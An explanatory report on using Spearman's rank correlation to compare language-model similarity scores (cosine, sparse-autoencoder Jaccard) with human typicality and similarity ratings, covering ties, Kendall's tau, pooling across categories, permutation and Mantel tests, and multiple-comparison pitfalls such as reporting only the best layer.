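# Rank correlation between model similarity scores and human judgments, and what weak correlations show about internal representations

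## What is compared, and the claims it is used for

Rank correlation between model similarity scores and human judgments is a method for checking whether a language model's internal states correspond to what people take words to mean. It compares two lists of numbers about the same items, one from people's ratings and one that a researcher computes from the model's internal numbers. Spearman's ρ, the correlation between the two sets of ranks, measures how similarly the lists order the items. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and around 0 for unrelated orders.

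In the 1970s, psychologists asked people to rate how good an example of its category an item is, a property they call typicality. A robin, for example, is a very typical bird and a penguin is not. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared language models with the ratings from three of these studies, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. For each item, they computed the similarity between the model's vector for the item ("robin") and its vector for the category name ("bird"), then correlated those similarities with the ratings. Suppose people rank four birds as robin, hawk, chicken, penguin, while the model's similarities rank them as robin, chicken, hawk, penguin. The rankings differ by one swap, and ρ is 0.8.

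### From a word to a score

A representation is the pattern of numbers inside a model that stands for an input. For the word "robin", it is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A language model first cuts text into tokens (whole words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one in a fixed table. This vector, called the token's static embedding, is the same for "bank" in every sentence. The model then passes the vectors through a series of processing stages called layers, each of which changes every vector using the surrounding text. After ten layers, the vector for "bank" in a sentence about rivers differs from the one in a sentence about loans. Researchers call these later vectors contextual embeddings, or hidden states.

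Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 2), the numerator is 4 and each length is √5, so the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. Because the lengths are divided out, doubling every entry of a leaves the cosine unchanged.

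Individual entries of such a vector seldom have a clear meaning, which is why some researchers first pass the vector through a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, describe the standard form. An SAE is a small network that encodes a vector x as a much longer list of numbers f and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = τ(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e),  x ≈ W_d f + b_d

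Here W_e and W_d are learned matrices, b_e and b_d are learned offsets, and τ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The SAE is trained to reconstruct its input accurately while keeping few entries of f non-zero. Each entry of f is called a latent, and it is active when its value is above zero. An SAE with about 16,000 latents might have one that is active mostly on text about feathers. Researchers who use SAEs hope that many latents each correspond to a single property that a person can recognise.

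Jaccard similarity compares two words by dividing the number of latents active for both by the number active for at least one. If "robin" activates latents 3, 8, 21 and 40, and "bird" activates 3, 8, 21, 77 and 90, they share three of six latents, so the score is 0.5. Jaccard similarity ignores activation magnitudes, so a barely active latent counts as much as a strongly active one.

### The readout

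The readout is the whole series of choices used to get a similarity score from a model. Bolik and colleagues put each word into the sentence frame "This is a {word}." and keep only the vectors at the word's own token positions in a fixed layer. If the word spans several tokens, they average its vectors. They then take the cosine with the category's averaged vector. For the SAE version, they collect every latent that is active on any of the word's tokens and compute the Jaccard similarity between this set and the category's. Collecting latents this way affects the score, because a three-token bird name gathers latents from all three tokens, and any that "bird" lacks enlarge the union and lower the score, regardless of which bird the word names.

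Each ρ describes a model together with a particular readout, and one model has many possible readouts. Two sentence frames, 24 layers, two ways of pooling tokens and two similarity measures give 192. *ExpertLens* (2025) took a plain cosine, a shifted cosine and a Jaccard similarity from the same language model and correlated each with the same human ratings. The similarity measure alone can change ρ. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), replacing cosine with a Spearman correlation between the entries of the two vectors raised one language model's ρ from 0.705 to 0.771 on one set of human ratings and from 0.668 to 0.755 on another. This Spearman correlation is separate from the one later computed between the similarity scores and the ratings. Other choices can matter less. Shani and colleagues report that their results held up under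 different sentence frames and ways of pooling.

### What people judge

Researchers who collect human judgments must first choose what question to ask. A cup and a mug are similar because they share a shape and a function. Coffee is related to a cup because the two turn up together, but they are hardly similar. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, built a set of 999 word pairs around this distinction. They paid 500 native English speakers to rate similarity and disregard mere association. They also compared association with similarity in pairs where people had produced the second word on seeing the first, estimating similarity from distance in WordNet, a hand-built taxonomy of English. Strength of association and similarity correlated at ρ = 0.65, yet over 10% of these pairs scored below 0.25 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, including refrigerator and food, and lung and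 disease.

Typicality is another kind of judgment, which relates an item to a category. Some researchers avoid rating scales by showing people three objects and asking for the odd one out. Someone who picks the hammer from robin, penguin and hammer has in effect judged the two birds to be the closest pair. With enough of these choices, researchers can build a map of all the objects, and participants don't have to decide what "6 out of 10" means.

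Agreement with one kind of human judgment doesn't guarantee agreement with another. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) used vectors for 1,854 objects, learned from human behaviour, and scored each object's typicality by multiplying its vector with the average vector of its category. The median correlation between these scores and published typicality ratings was 0.55 across categories. A language model that reproduced the vectors exactly would also get 0.55 if its typicality scores were calculated the same way.

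If a language model's word vectors mostly reflect which words occur near each other in text, they will tend to place *car* closer to *petrol* than to *bike*. People who rate relatedness may well agree with that ordering, but people who rate similarity will not. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) gives figures for GloVe, a widely used set of static embeddings built from counts of neighbouring words. WordSim-353 and MEN contain word pairs rated for relatedness, while SimLex-999 contains pairs rated for similarity.

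| GloVe vectors (Wikipedia and newswire text) | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | MEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, 50 numbers per word | 0.448 | 0.265 | 0.652 |
| 2014, 300 numbers per word | 0.544 | 0.371 | 0.737 |
| 2024, 300 numbers per word | 0.486 | 0.338 | 0.690 |

Making the 2014 vectors six times longer raises ρ by about 0.1, while testing the same 300-number vectors on MEN instead of SimLex-999 raises it by 0.37. The kind of judgment probably doesn't explain all of that gap, because the collections also contain different words: SimLex-999 includes verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns, while MEN has only concrete nouns. But the direction of the gap fits a 2014 finding by Hill and colleagues that every model they tried captured association better than similarity. The ranking of models can also change between collections. Among the older embeddings in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual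 representations from language prediction*, FastText did best on the relatedness set MTurk-771 with 0.753, and BERT, an early language model, did best on SimLex-999 with 0.581.

### From 65 word pairs to a league table

The method is older than any of these models. In 1965 Rubenstein and Goodenough tested whether words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, the idea now known as the distributional hypothesis. They had 51 people rate the similarity of 65 pairs of nouns from 0 to 4. *Roget's Thesaurus as a Lexical Resource for Natural Language Processing* (2012) reprints the ratings: gem and jewel got 3.94, coast and shore 3.60. Shared context rose with similarity of meaning, but Rubenstein and Goodenough cautioned that it was a reliable criterion only for detecting pairs that are very similar in meaning. Later users of their pairs mostly overlooked this caution.

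WordSim-353 followed in 2002. *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection* (Gabrilovich, 2002) reports that 13 people rated the first 153 pairs and 16 people rated the other 200, and that the instructions asked for relatedness from 0 to 10, although the dataset is named for similarity. Hill and colleagues quote instructions that mix the two notions by asking raters for a "similarity score" on a scale from "totally unrelated" to "very closely related". Coffee and cup scored 6.8, higher than car and train.

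Collections like these became benchmarks. A researcher with new word vectors computed the cosine for each pair, calculated Spearman's ρ between the cosines and the average ratings, and claimed progress if ρ was higher than the previous result. *RG-65 Test Collection (State of the art)*, a results page of the Association for Computational Linguistics, lists systems in order of their ρ on the 1965 pairs, from 0.609 to 0.920.

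Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016), in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, argued that using word similarity tasks to evaluate word vectors was unsustainable. Their seven objections concerned static word vectors and comparisons between them, but several also apply to language models.

Some objections concern what the human ratings measure. The collections confuse similarity with relatedness, and Faruqui and colleagues doubted that separating them would settle which of the two a model ought to capture. Vectors trained for a particular task may also reasonably differ from human similarity judgments. For example, in a network that tags parts of speech, "cat" and "man" may be close because both are nouns. The ratings also allow for only one sense per word. WordSim-353 rates "bank" and "money" at 8.5 out of 10, which penalises a vector for "bank" that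 mostly reflects the riverbank sense. Later work has dealt with this problem better than with the others. Contextual embeddings give a word different vectors in different sentences, and Shani and colleagues checked their typicality data for words with several senses and found few. There is still no general answer to which human relation models should be compared with, so researchers have to choose one and state their choice.

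Another objection is that a method can be tuned on the same pairs used to test it. The ten collections that Faruqui and colleagues list average 781 pairs each and aren't divided into tuning and test sets, so anyone who adjusted a method until ρ rose was fitting it to the test. Some researchers already avoided this by tuning on one collection and reporting results on the others. The same problem arises with language models when a researcher tries every layer and reports the best result. Shani and colleagues avoided it in their contextual analysis by choosing the layer that best grouped items into categories, a criterion separate from the typicality correlation.

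Papers also left out significance tests for the difference between two models. Such tests existed by 2015, but *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods* (Bakarov, 2018) still listed their omission among the field's problems. *Can Embeddings Adequately Represent Medical Terminology?* (2020) ran such tests on medical terms and found that some existing collections were too small to show which embedding or similarity measure was better.

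Cosine reflects how common words are as well as what they mean. Faruqui and colleagues review work that found "hubs", words whose vectors lie close to a great many others, and a tendency for words of similar frequency to be neighbours. Sampling rare and common words evenly doesn't remove the effect. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression over 1,406 word pairs in which cosine fell as the words became more frequent, and frequency accounted for about 6% of the variation in cosine. That share is small, but an influence of this size could produce or hide part of a weak correlation with human ratings.

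The remaining objection was that a high ρ did not predict good performance when the vectors were used in tasks such as parsing or text classification. Faruqui and colleagues recommended testing vectors on the task they were meant for instead. Bakarov pointed out that this gives no overall measure of quality either, since success on one task does not correlate with success on another. Researchers kept using word-similarity tests, as the GloVe figures from 2025 show.

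### Three claims

Earlier work used the comparison to rank word vectors, which requires only a score that is higher for better vectors. Researchers who now correlate a language model's internal states with typicality ratings usually want to learn something about the model, and they use the correlations to support at least three different claims.

The prediction claim is that, for these items and this readout, a higher score tends to go with a higher human rating. Spearman's ρ measures this directly. The claim does not include a reason for the relationship, so if common birds are also typical birds, it could be true of a score that depends only on word frequency.

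The organisation claim is that the representation arranges items as human judgments do. It concerns the representational geometry, which is the pattern of similarities among all the items. For a category of 50 birds, the typicality comparison uses 50 cosines, one between each bird and the word "bird", and leaves out the 1,225 similarities between pairs of birds. Robin and hawk can have the same cosine with "bird" whether they lie next to each other or on opposite sides of it, and ρ will be identical in both cases. A test of organisation therefore has to include more of the pattern. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) uses Procrustes analysis to fit a model's whole space of object concepts to a space derived from human judgments. This method shifts, rotates and rescales one set of points to match another, and measures how much of the variation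 the match explains. The paper then examines which attributes of an object, including typicality, are associated with a poor match for that object.

Rejecting the claim about organisation also requires broader evidence. Shani and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between cosine similarity and human typicality ratings, and inferred that the models' internal concept geometries differ from those of humans. The correlations measure how well an item's cosine with its category name predicts typicality, so the inference about organisation depends on how well that cosine represents the rest of the geometry.

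The use claim is that the model relies on this organisation when it computes. A researcher's formula can pick up information in a layer even if no later layer uses it. To test for use, a researcher has to intervene, for example by changing the vector for "penguin" to be more like that of a typical bird, then run the rest of the model and see whether its output changes as the human notion would predict. The model might, for instance, become more likely to apply to penguins a fact it has just read about birds. A correlation between scores and ratings involves no such intervention, so even a ρ of 0.9 would not test the use claim.

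## How Spearman's rank correlation is computed

Spearman's ρ is the Pearson correlation of two sets of ranks. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the points on a scatterplot follow a straight line. For paired values x and y with means x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The numerator is large and positive when items above the average on one list tend to be above the average on the other. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. To get ρ, a researcher ranks the human ratings and the similarity scores separately, then applies the formula to the ranks. Rank 1 can go to the highest or lowest value, as long as both lists are ranked in the same direction.

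### Six birds

Suppose people order six birds from most to least typical, and a model's cosines with the word "bird" put them in a different order.

| Bird | Human rank | Model rank | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| sparrow | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| hawk | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| owl | 4 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| chicken | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| penguin | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The mean rank is 3.5 in both lists. Robin is 2.5 below the mean in the human list and 0.5 below it in the model's, so it adds (−2.5)(−0.5) = 1.25 to the numerator. The products for all six birds sum to 11.5. The squared deviations sum to 17.5 in each list, so ρ = 11.5/17.5 ≈ 0.66.

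Both lists give 17.5 because both contain the numbers 1 to 6. For the ranks 1 to n the sum of squared deviations is always (n³ − n)/12, as *Robust Updating of a Risk Prediction Model by Integrating External Ranking Information* (2026) derives. Call this sum S and the numerator P. Then ρ = P/S, and multiplying out the squared differences gives Σd² = 2S − 2P. Substituting for P produces the shortcut found in most textbooks:

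ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In the example Σd² is 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/210 ≈ 0.66, as before.

### Tied scores

The shortcut works only if each rank from 1 to n occurs exactly once. Hurley (2025), in *Completing and studentising Spearman's correlation in the presence of ties*, describes the standard treatment of items with equal scores, which gives each the average of the ranks they would otherwise fill. In a small example from *Degree-degree dependencies in directed networks with heavy-tailed degrees* (2013), the values 1, 2, 1, 3, 3, ranked from highest to lowest, get the ranks 4.5, 3, 4.5, 1.5, 1.5. These ranks add up to 15, just as 1 to 5 do, but their squared deviations from the mean add up to 9 instead of 10. The shortcut uses 10, so it gives a wrong answer. The Pearson formula still works because it uses each list's actual sum of squared deviations.

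Jaccard similarities often tie because they are ratios of small whole numbers, while cosines have many decimal places and almost never tie. If "bird" and every bird name each activated 20 latents, they could share between 0 and 20 of them. That allows only 21 different scores, so a category of 50 birds would have to contain ties. Real words activate different numbers of latents, which makes more scores possible, but every word that shares no latent with the category name still scores exactly zero. Human ratings can also tie, since the average of ten people's whole-number ratings is always a multiple of 0.1.

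Bartelmann and Schneider (1993), in *Large-Scale correlations between QSOs and IRAS galaxies*, describe an extreme case from astronomy. They counted the galaxies in 25 small cells of sky around each distant radio source in their sample, and many of the cells were empty. If all the cells are empty, they point out, using average ranks with the shortcut formula gives a correlation of 0.5, however many cells there are. With 25 cells, a correlation of 0.5 would appear to have only a 0.4% probability of arising by chance. The Pearson formula would divide by zero here and correctly give no value, because identical scores have no order to compare.

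Less extreme ties can also cause large errors. Suppose penguin is the only one of the six birds that shares latents with "bird". Penguin then has model rank 1, and the other five birds share rank 4. The Pearson formula gives ρ = −0.65, while the shortcut gives −0.14. Some algebra shows that, with average ranks, the shortcut is too high whenever the correct ρ is below 0.5. Weak correlations are all below 0.5, so using the shortcut on Jaccard scores would overstate every weak positive result and might turn a slightly negative one positive. The standard functions in R and SciPy avoid this by applying the Pearson formula to average ranks, so the error is mainly a risk in hand-written code.

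Even with the correct formula, leaving items tied can give a higher ρ than ordering them at random would on average. Suppose a Jaccard score keeps the model ranks of robin, sparrow and hawk from the table but gives owl, chicken and penguin zero each. The model ranks are now 3, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, and ρ is 0.76. If the researcher put the three tied birds in random order instead, ρ would average 0.71 over the six possible orders.

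Neuroscientists have met this problem in representational similarity analysis, a method that compares two systems through the dissimilarities between all pairs of items. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) proposes using ρₐ, the average ρ over random orders of the tied items. It can be calculated without drawing random orders, by using the average ranks in the numerator and the sum for untied ranks in the denominator. Here ρₐ is 12.5/17.5, or 0.71. The choice between ρ and ρₐ matters most when comparing a readout that produces many ties with one that produces none, as Bolik and colleagues do with Jaccard similarity and cosine.

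### Counting pairs instead

Kendall's τ measures agreement between two orders by counting pairs of items. Six birds make 15 pairs. The people and the model order 11 of these pairs alike and 4 oppositely: robin and sparrow, robin and hawk, owl and chicken, owl and penguin. Kendall's τ is the difference between the two counts divided by the number of pairs:

τ = (11 − 4)/15 ≈ 0.47

Definitions of τ vary, so comparing figures requires checking the formula first. *Robust Updating of a Risk Prediction Model by Integrating External Ranking Information* defines τ as the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, which would be 0.73 for the six birds.

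A τ of 0.47 and a ρ of 0.66 describe the same data, so a τ from one paper is not directly comparable with a ρ from another, and there is no fixed conversion between them. If the model had ranked the birds 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, it would again have reversed four pairs, all involving robin. τ would still be 0.47, but ρ would fall to 0.43. Because ρ squares the differences in rank, one badly misplaced bird lowers it more than several slightly misplaced ones. The share of correctly ordered pairs can be calculated exactly from τ but only approximately from ρ.

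The simplest version of τ, called τₐ, counts a tied pair as neither alike nor opposite but keeps it in the denominator. With owl, chicken and penguin tied, τₐ is (10 − 2)/15 ≈ 0.53, the same as its average when the three birds are put in random order, so ties bring no advantage. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* recommends τₐ for models that predict ties. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* followed this advice when comparing neural networks with categorical models of human similarity judgments. A categorical model that predicts only whether two objects belong to the same category produces many ties, and ordinary ρ could have favoured it for that reason alone.

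### Why researchers use ranks

Rating scales are ordinal. A typicality rating of 6 is higher than a rating of 5, but the step from 5 to 6 may not mean the same to a rater as the step from 2 to 3. Pearson's r treats the two steps as equal when it is computed on the ratings themselves.

Cosine values have no natural unit either. In *semanticfa*, a paper on software for analysing questionnaires, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) computed the cosines between all 1,225 pairs of statements from a 50-item personality questionnaire. The lowest was 0.394 and the highest 0.938. "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot", which few people would call similar, had a cosine of 0.63. In another embedding model they discuss, "I am the life of the party" and "I make friends easily" had a cosine of only 0.32. A cosine of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what other cosines the same model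 produces.

Spearman's ρ stays the same under any change to the scores that preserves their order, whereas Pearson's r can change. Suppose four items have typicality ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and cosines 0.50, 0.51, 0.53, 0.90. The orders agree perfectly, so ρ is 1, but r is 0.81 because the points don't lie on a line. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* gives scale invariance as its reason for preferring Spearman's correlation to Pearson's, though r also stays the same if someone doubles every score or adds 3 to it. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) states the reason more exactly: ranks reduce sensitivity to rescaling and to other monotone distortions, which stretch or squeeze a scale without changing the order.

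Using ranks requires very few assumptions about how scores and ratings are related. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* orders the alternatives by strictness. Euclidean distance requires the predicted values to match in absolute size. Cosine similarity allows an overall change of scale, and Pearson's r also allows a different zero point. Rank correlation does not require a linear relationship either, and the paper calls it the "lowest bar for a relationship". A low ρ therefore has fewer possible explanations than a low r, because an unevenly stretched scale cannot cause it.

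### What ranks discard

Converting ratings to ranks discards the distances between them. Suppose people rate robin 6.9, sparrow 6.8, chicken 4.0 and penguin 2.1. A model that swaps robin and sparrow makes a tiny mistake at most, while one that swaps chicken and penguin misses a difference of nearly two points. In an otherwise correct ranking of six birds, swapping either adjacent pair lowers ρ from 1 to 0.94.

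The first swap might only reflect which people happened to do the rating. *Transformation of Mean Opinion Scores to Avoid Misleading of Ranked based Statistical Techniques* (2020) examines this problem in speech-quality research, where listeners' average ratings are often very close together. Giving two averages separate ranks when they should count as tied changes ρ, and the paper's calculations show that the effect is strong when there are fewer than 15 items. In a small category with several near-equal ratings, ρ can therefore depend partly on differences too small to mean anything.

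Spearman's ρ can also miss relations that are not monotone, such as when one score first falls and then rises as the other increases. For example, if the human values are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and the model scores are 4, 1, 0, 1, 4, each model score is the square of the human value, so the human value determines it completely. But ρ and r are both 0, because the falling half cancels the rising half.

Yanitski and Westbury found a curved relation in their questionnaire data. In the dataset they used, 874,434 people had rated how well each statement described them. The human data are correlations between these answers, not judgments of whether the statements meant similar things. Two statements correlate positively if people who agree with one tend to agree with the other.

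Pairs of statements with a human correlation above 0.20 had a mean embedding similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.56 for pairs within 0.10 of zero and 0.58 for pairs below −0.20. Similarity rose as correlations became more positive but hardly changed as they became more negative. The overall Pearson correlation of 0.46 does not show this difference. A straight line accounted for 21% of the variance in similarity, and a curve for 40%. When Yanitski and Westbury ignored the sign of the human correlations, r rose to 0.53, though they give no margin of error for the difference. They also chose the three cutoffs after looking at the scatterplot, so the three averages describe the shape of the data but do not test a prediction.

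Most of the pairs on the negative side join statements that describe opposite ends of the same trait, such as being talkative and being quiet. These pairs had a mean similarity of 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 for pairs about different traits. Pairs that describe the same end of a trait averaged 0.71. The embeddings therefore distinguish agreement from opposition, but they don't distinguish opposite statements from unrelated ones. A scatterplot shows this pattern, but computing ρ instead of r would not have revealed it, because ranking can straighten a curve only if the curve always rises or always falls.

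### Pooled and separate categories

A researcher with typicality ratings for several categories can compute one ρ over all the items or a separate ρ for each category. These methods can give completely different results. In this invented example, two models give cosines between "bird" and three birds, and between "furniture" and three items of furniture.

| Item | Human rating | Cosine, model A | Cosine, model B |
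|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 7 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| hawk | 6 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| penguin | 5 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| lamp | 4 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| rug | 3 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| vase | 2 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Model A reverses the order within each category, so ρ is −1 for both the birds and the furniture. But over all six items, ρ is 0.54, because the birds have both higher ratings and higher cosines than the furniture. Model B orders both categories perfectly, but its ρ over all six items is −0.54, because its cosines are higher for the furniture, which has the lower ratings.

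Differences in level like these can easily have causes unrelated to typicality. Cosine varies with how common a word is, for instance, and every item in a category is compared with the same category name. If "furniture" has lower cosines than "bird" with almost everything, all the furniture items rank lower in the pooled ranking. Human ratings can also differ in level if the researchers happened to choose better examples for one category than for another.

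In the questionnaire data, for example, the 115 pairs that describe the same end of a trait have both higher similarities and higher correlations between answers than the 1,000 pairs about different traits. Part of the overall correlation of 0.46 comes from this gap between groups, which could exist even if similarity and answer correlations were unrelated within each group.

Bolik and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking the items and computing ρ within each category. This suits typicality data because people judge how typical a robin is relative to other birds, not to lamps. However, each ρ then uses far fewer items, only about 31 on average in the typicality data, and a researcher who keeps the categories separate has 34 coefficients to interpret for every readout.

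## Significance tests and corrections for many comparisons

With about 31 items per category, some of those 34 coefficients will be well above zero even if the model's scores are unrelated to typicality. A significance test measures how easily chance could produce a given ρ. It starts by assuming a null hypothesis, here that the scores and the ratings are unrelated. The p-value is the probability of getting a ρ at least as far from zero as the observed one if that assumption is true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the result significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it does not measure the size of the correlation.

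### The p-value of a single ρ

If scores and ratings are unrelated, every way of assigning the model's ranks to the items is equally likely. Six birds have 720 possible orders. Of these, 63 give a ρ at least as high as the 0.66 in the previous section's example, and another 63 give −0.66 or lower. With only six birds, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would therefore occur by chance about one time in six (p = 126/720 = 0.175).

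This is a permutation test. With 31 birds there are more than 10³³ orders, so researchers draw a random sample of shuffles instead of listing them all. If b of N shuffles give a ρ at least as extreme as the observed one, then

p = (b + 1) / (N + 1)

*Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* uses this formula with 5,000 shuffles. Adding 1 counts the observed order among the possible ones, so p can never be zero. The smallest p-value that 5,000 shuffles can give is 1/5,001, or about 0.0002.

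Statistical software often uses a formula instead of shuffling:

t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

The software compares t with Student's t distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavy tails, using n − 2 degrees of freedom. For the six birds, t is 1.74 and p is 0.16, close to the exact p-value of 0.175.

An even simpler approximation shows how p depends on the number of items, n. When scores and ratings are unrelated, ρ has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/(n − 1). *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) notes that the threshold for significance is therefore z/√(n − 1), where z is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level.

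| Items | Smallest significant ρ (two-sided, 5%) |
|---|---|
| 31 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.28 |
| 97 | 0.20 |
| 385 | 0.10 |
| 1,049 | 0.06 |

Quadrupling the number of items roughly halves the smallest correlation that is significant at the 0.05 level. A ρ of 0.20 has a p-value of about 0.27 with 31 items, 0.05 with 97, and one in ten billion with 1,049. In a category of average size, which has about 31 items, a correlation must reach 0.36 to be significant, and that is above the weak range. Over all 1,049 items, nearly every weak correlation is significant.

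Strictly speaking, these tests check for independence, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation. In the U-shaped example of the previous section, ρ was 0 although the human value completely determined the model's score. *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (Yu and Hutson, 2020) simulated datasets whose variables were uncorrelated but dependent, and counted false positives at a nominal 5% level. When the two variables were the sum and the difference of the same two heavy-tailed quantities, the t test's false positive rate rose from 6.3% with 10 items to 7.3% with 200. For points spread evenly round a circle, the rate was 1.2% with 10 items. The ordinary permutation test also gave too many false positives in the first case and too few in the second.

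Yu and Hutson's remedy is to divide ρ by an estimate of its own spread, both in the real data and in every shuffle. The divisor is τ̂ (unconnected with Kendall's τ), where

τ̂² = μ̂₂₂ / (μ̂₂₀ μ̂₀₂)

Here μ̂₂₂ is the average, over items, of the squared deviation of one rank times the squared deviation of the other, and μ̂₂₀ and μ̂₀₂ are the variances of the two sets of ranks. Under independence, τ̂ is close to 1 and the division changes little. In the simulations, this test's error rate stayed near 5% even with 10 items. *Randomization Inference* (2024), a review, explains that with the division, the test remains exact for independent variables and becomes accurate as the sample grows for variables that are only uncorrelated. A distortion of one or two percentage points matters only for results close to the threshold, but Yu and Hutson also found that the distortion grew with the strength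 of the dependence.

### When the observations are pairs

Shuffling also assumes that the items are independent observations. Random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, badly violate this assumption. Two unrelated walks often correlate strongly because each drifts. As *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* points out, shuffling one walk destroys its dependence over time, so the shuffled series are not a fair comparison for the real one. Word lists can have a mild form of the same problem. If a category contains ten songbirds and ten seabirds, and the birds within each group have similar vectors and ratings, the 20 birds amount to fewer than 20 independent observations.

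The problem always arises when a researcher compares all pairs of items, as a test of representational geometry does. Fifty items, such as the questionnaire statements that Yanitski and Westbury compared, give 1,225 pairs, and each item belongs to 49 of them. If one item is a hub, with a high cosine to almost everything, all 49 of its similarities rise together. The significance threshold would be a ρ of 0.056 for 1,225 independent observations and 0.28 for 50. The right threshold can lie anywhere between the two, depending on how strongly the similarities are correlated with one another.

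The Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel published in 1967, derives the significance threshold from the data. The researcher arranges the model's similarities in a square table with one row and one column per item, does the same with the human judgments, and computes ρ over the 1,225 cells on one side of the diagonal. The researcher then shuffles the items of one table, moving each row together with its column, and recomputes ρ. Repeating this several thousand times shows what values of ρ arise when the items of the two tables are matched at random.

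Because the shuffle moves whole items, each shuffled table keeps its hubs and clusters under different names. Shuffling the pairs would break up these patterns. With four birds, the six similarities can be ordered in 720 ways, but the birds' names can be reassigned in only 24. The smallest possible p-value with four birds is therefore 1/24, or about 0.04, not the 1/720 obtainable by shuffling pairs.

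*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* includes this procedure as the stimulus-label randomization test, and neuroscientists still use it. For example, *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* shuffles the condition labels before building each table. A typicality comparison has only one score per item, so an ordinary shuffle of the items is enough.

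### Hundreds of tests

On average, one in 20 tests of a true null hypothesis gives p below 0.05. A researcher who tests 34 categories at each of 20 layers runs 680 tests. If the scores are unrelated to typicality in every test, about 34 of the 680 will still be significant. With three models, the expected number rises to 102.

Bolik and colleagues computed a ρ for each category across layers, several types of SAE and models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In their main results, which come from the smallest model, the coefficients for SAE-based scores fluctuate around zero in most categories. They based their conclusion on that overall pattern. Someone who searched the same coefficients for categories where the SAE "works" could expect to find a few.

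In a well-known 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and tested many small volumes of its tissue without correcting for the number of tests. This analysis, which was standard at the time, found regions of the salmon that predicted the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs a similar test on a language model. It passes 300 film-review sentences through a BERT network with random, untrained weights, averages each sentence's vectors, and correlates the main dimensions of variation at each layer with whether the review is positive. Many combinations of layer and dimension reach p < 0.05.

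According to the paper, these correlations are individually weak, and a correction for multiple tests should remove them. But it also describes harder cases, in which an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than the same analysis finds in a randomised network. A correction cannot remove these effects because they are statistically real, even without any training, perhaps because positive and negative reviews use different words. To detect such cases, a researcher has to run the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the model and compare the results.

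The number of significant results is less informative than it seems, because the tests are not independent. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so a category that is significant by chance at layer 10 will often be significant at layers 9 and 11 too. This doesn't change the expected number of false positives, which is 34, but it makes the actual number vary far more from study to study. If all 680 tests were independent, 60 or more false positives would be extremely rare. If all 20 layers gave identical scores, three of the 34 categories being significant by chance would produce 60, and 60 or more would occur about a quarter of the time. Real layers fall between these two cases, so the probability does too.

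### Reporting only the best layer

A paper that reports one ρ may still rest on many tests. Suppose a researcher computes ρ at 20 layers, tests each at the 0.05 level, and reports only the highest. If the layers were independent and every null hypothesis were true, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A reader who sees only the reported p-value can't tell that it was the best of 20. The same problem arises when a researcher tries several options for any other part of the readout and reports the best result. If every null hypothesis were true, the 192 readouts counted earlier in this report would yield about ten significant results by chance.

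*ExpertLens*, for example, states openly that one of its figures shows ρ for Jaccard similarity only at the best-performing cutoff for counting a unit as active, with a bootstrap interval around it. Such intervals reflect which word pairs happened to be in the dataset. They include the effect of choosing the best cutoff only if the researcher repeats the choice in every resample. Choosing the best of a handful of cutoffs probably has a small effect, but choosing the best of 20 layers when categories are small can account for the whole result.

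A permutation test can account for the choice of the best layer. The researcher shuffles the human ratings, computes ρ at all 20 layers with the shuffled list, and keeps only the largest absolute value. After several thousand shuffles, these maxima show how large the best of 20 correlations tends to be when the model's scores are unrelated to the ratings. The p-value of the reported layer is the share of maxima at least as large as its absolute ρ, with the same addition of 1 as before.

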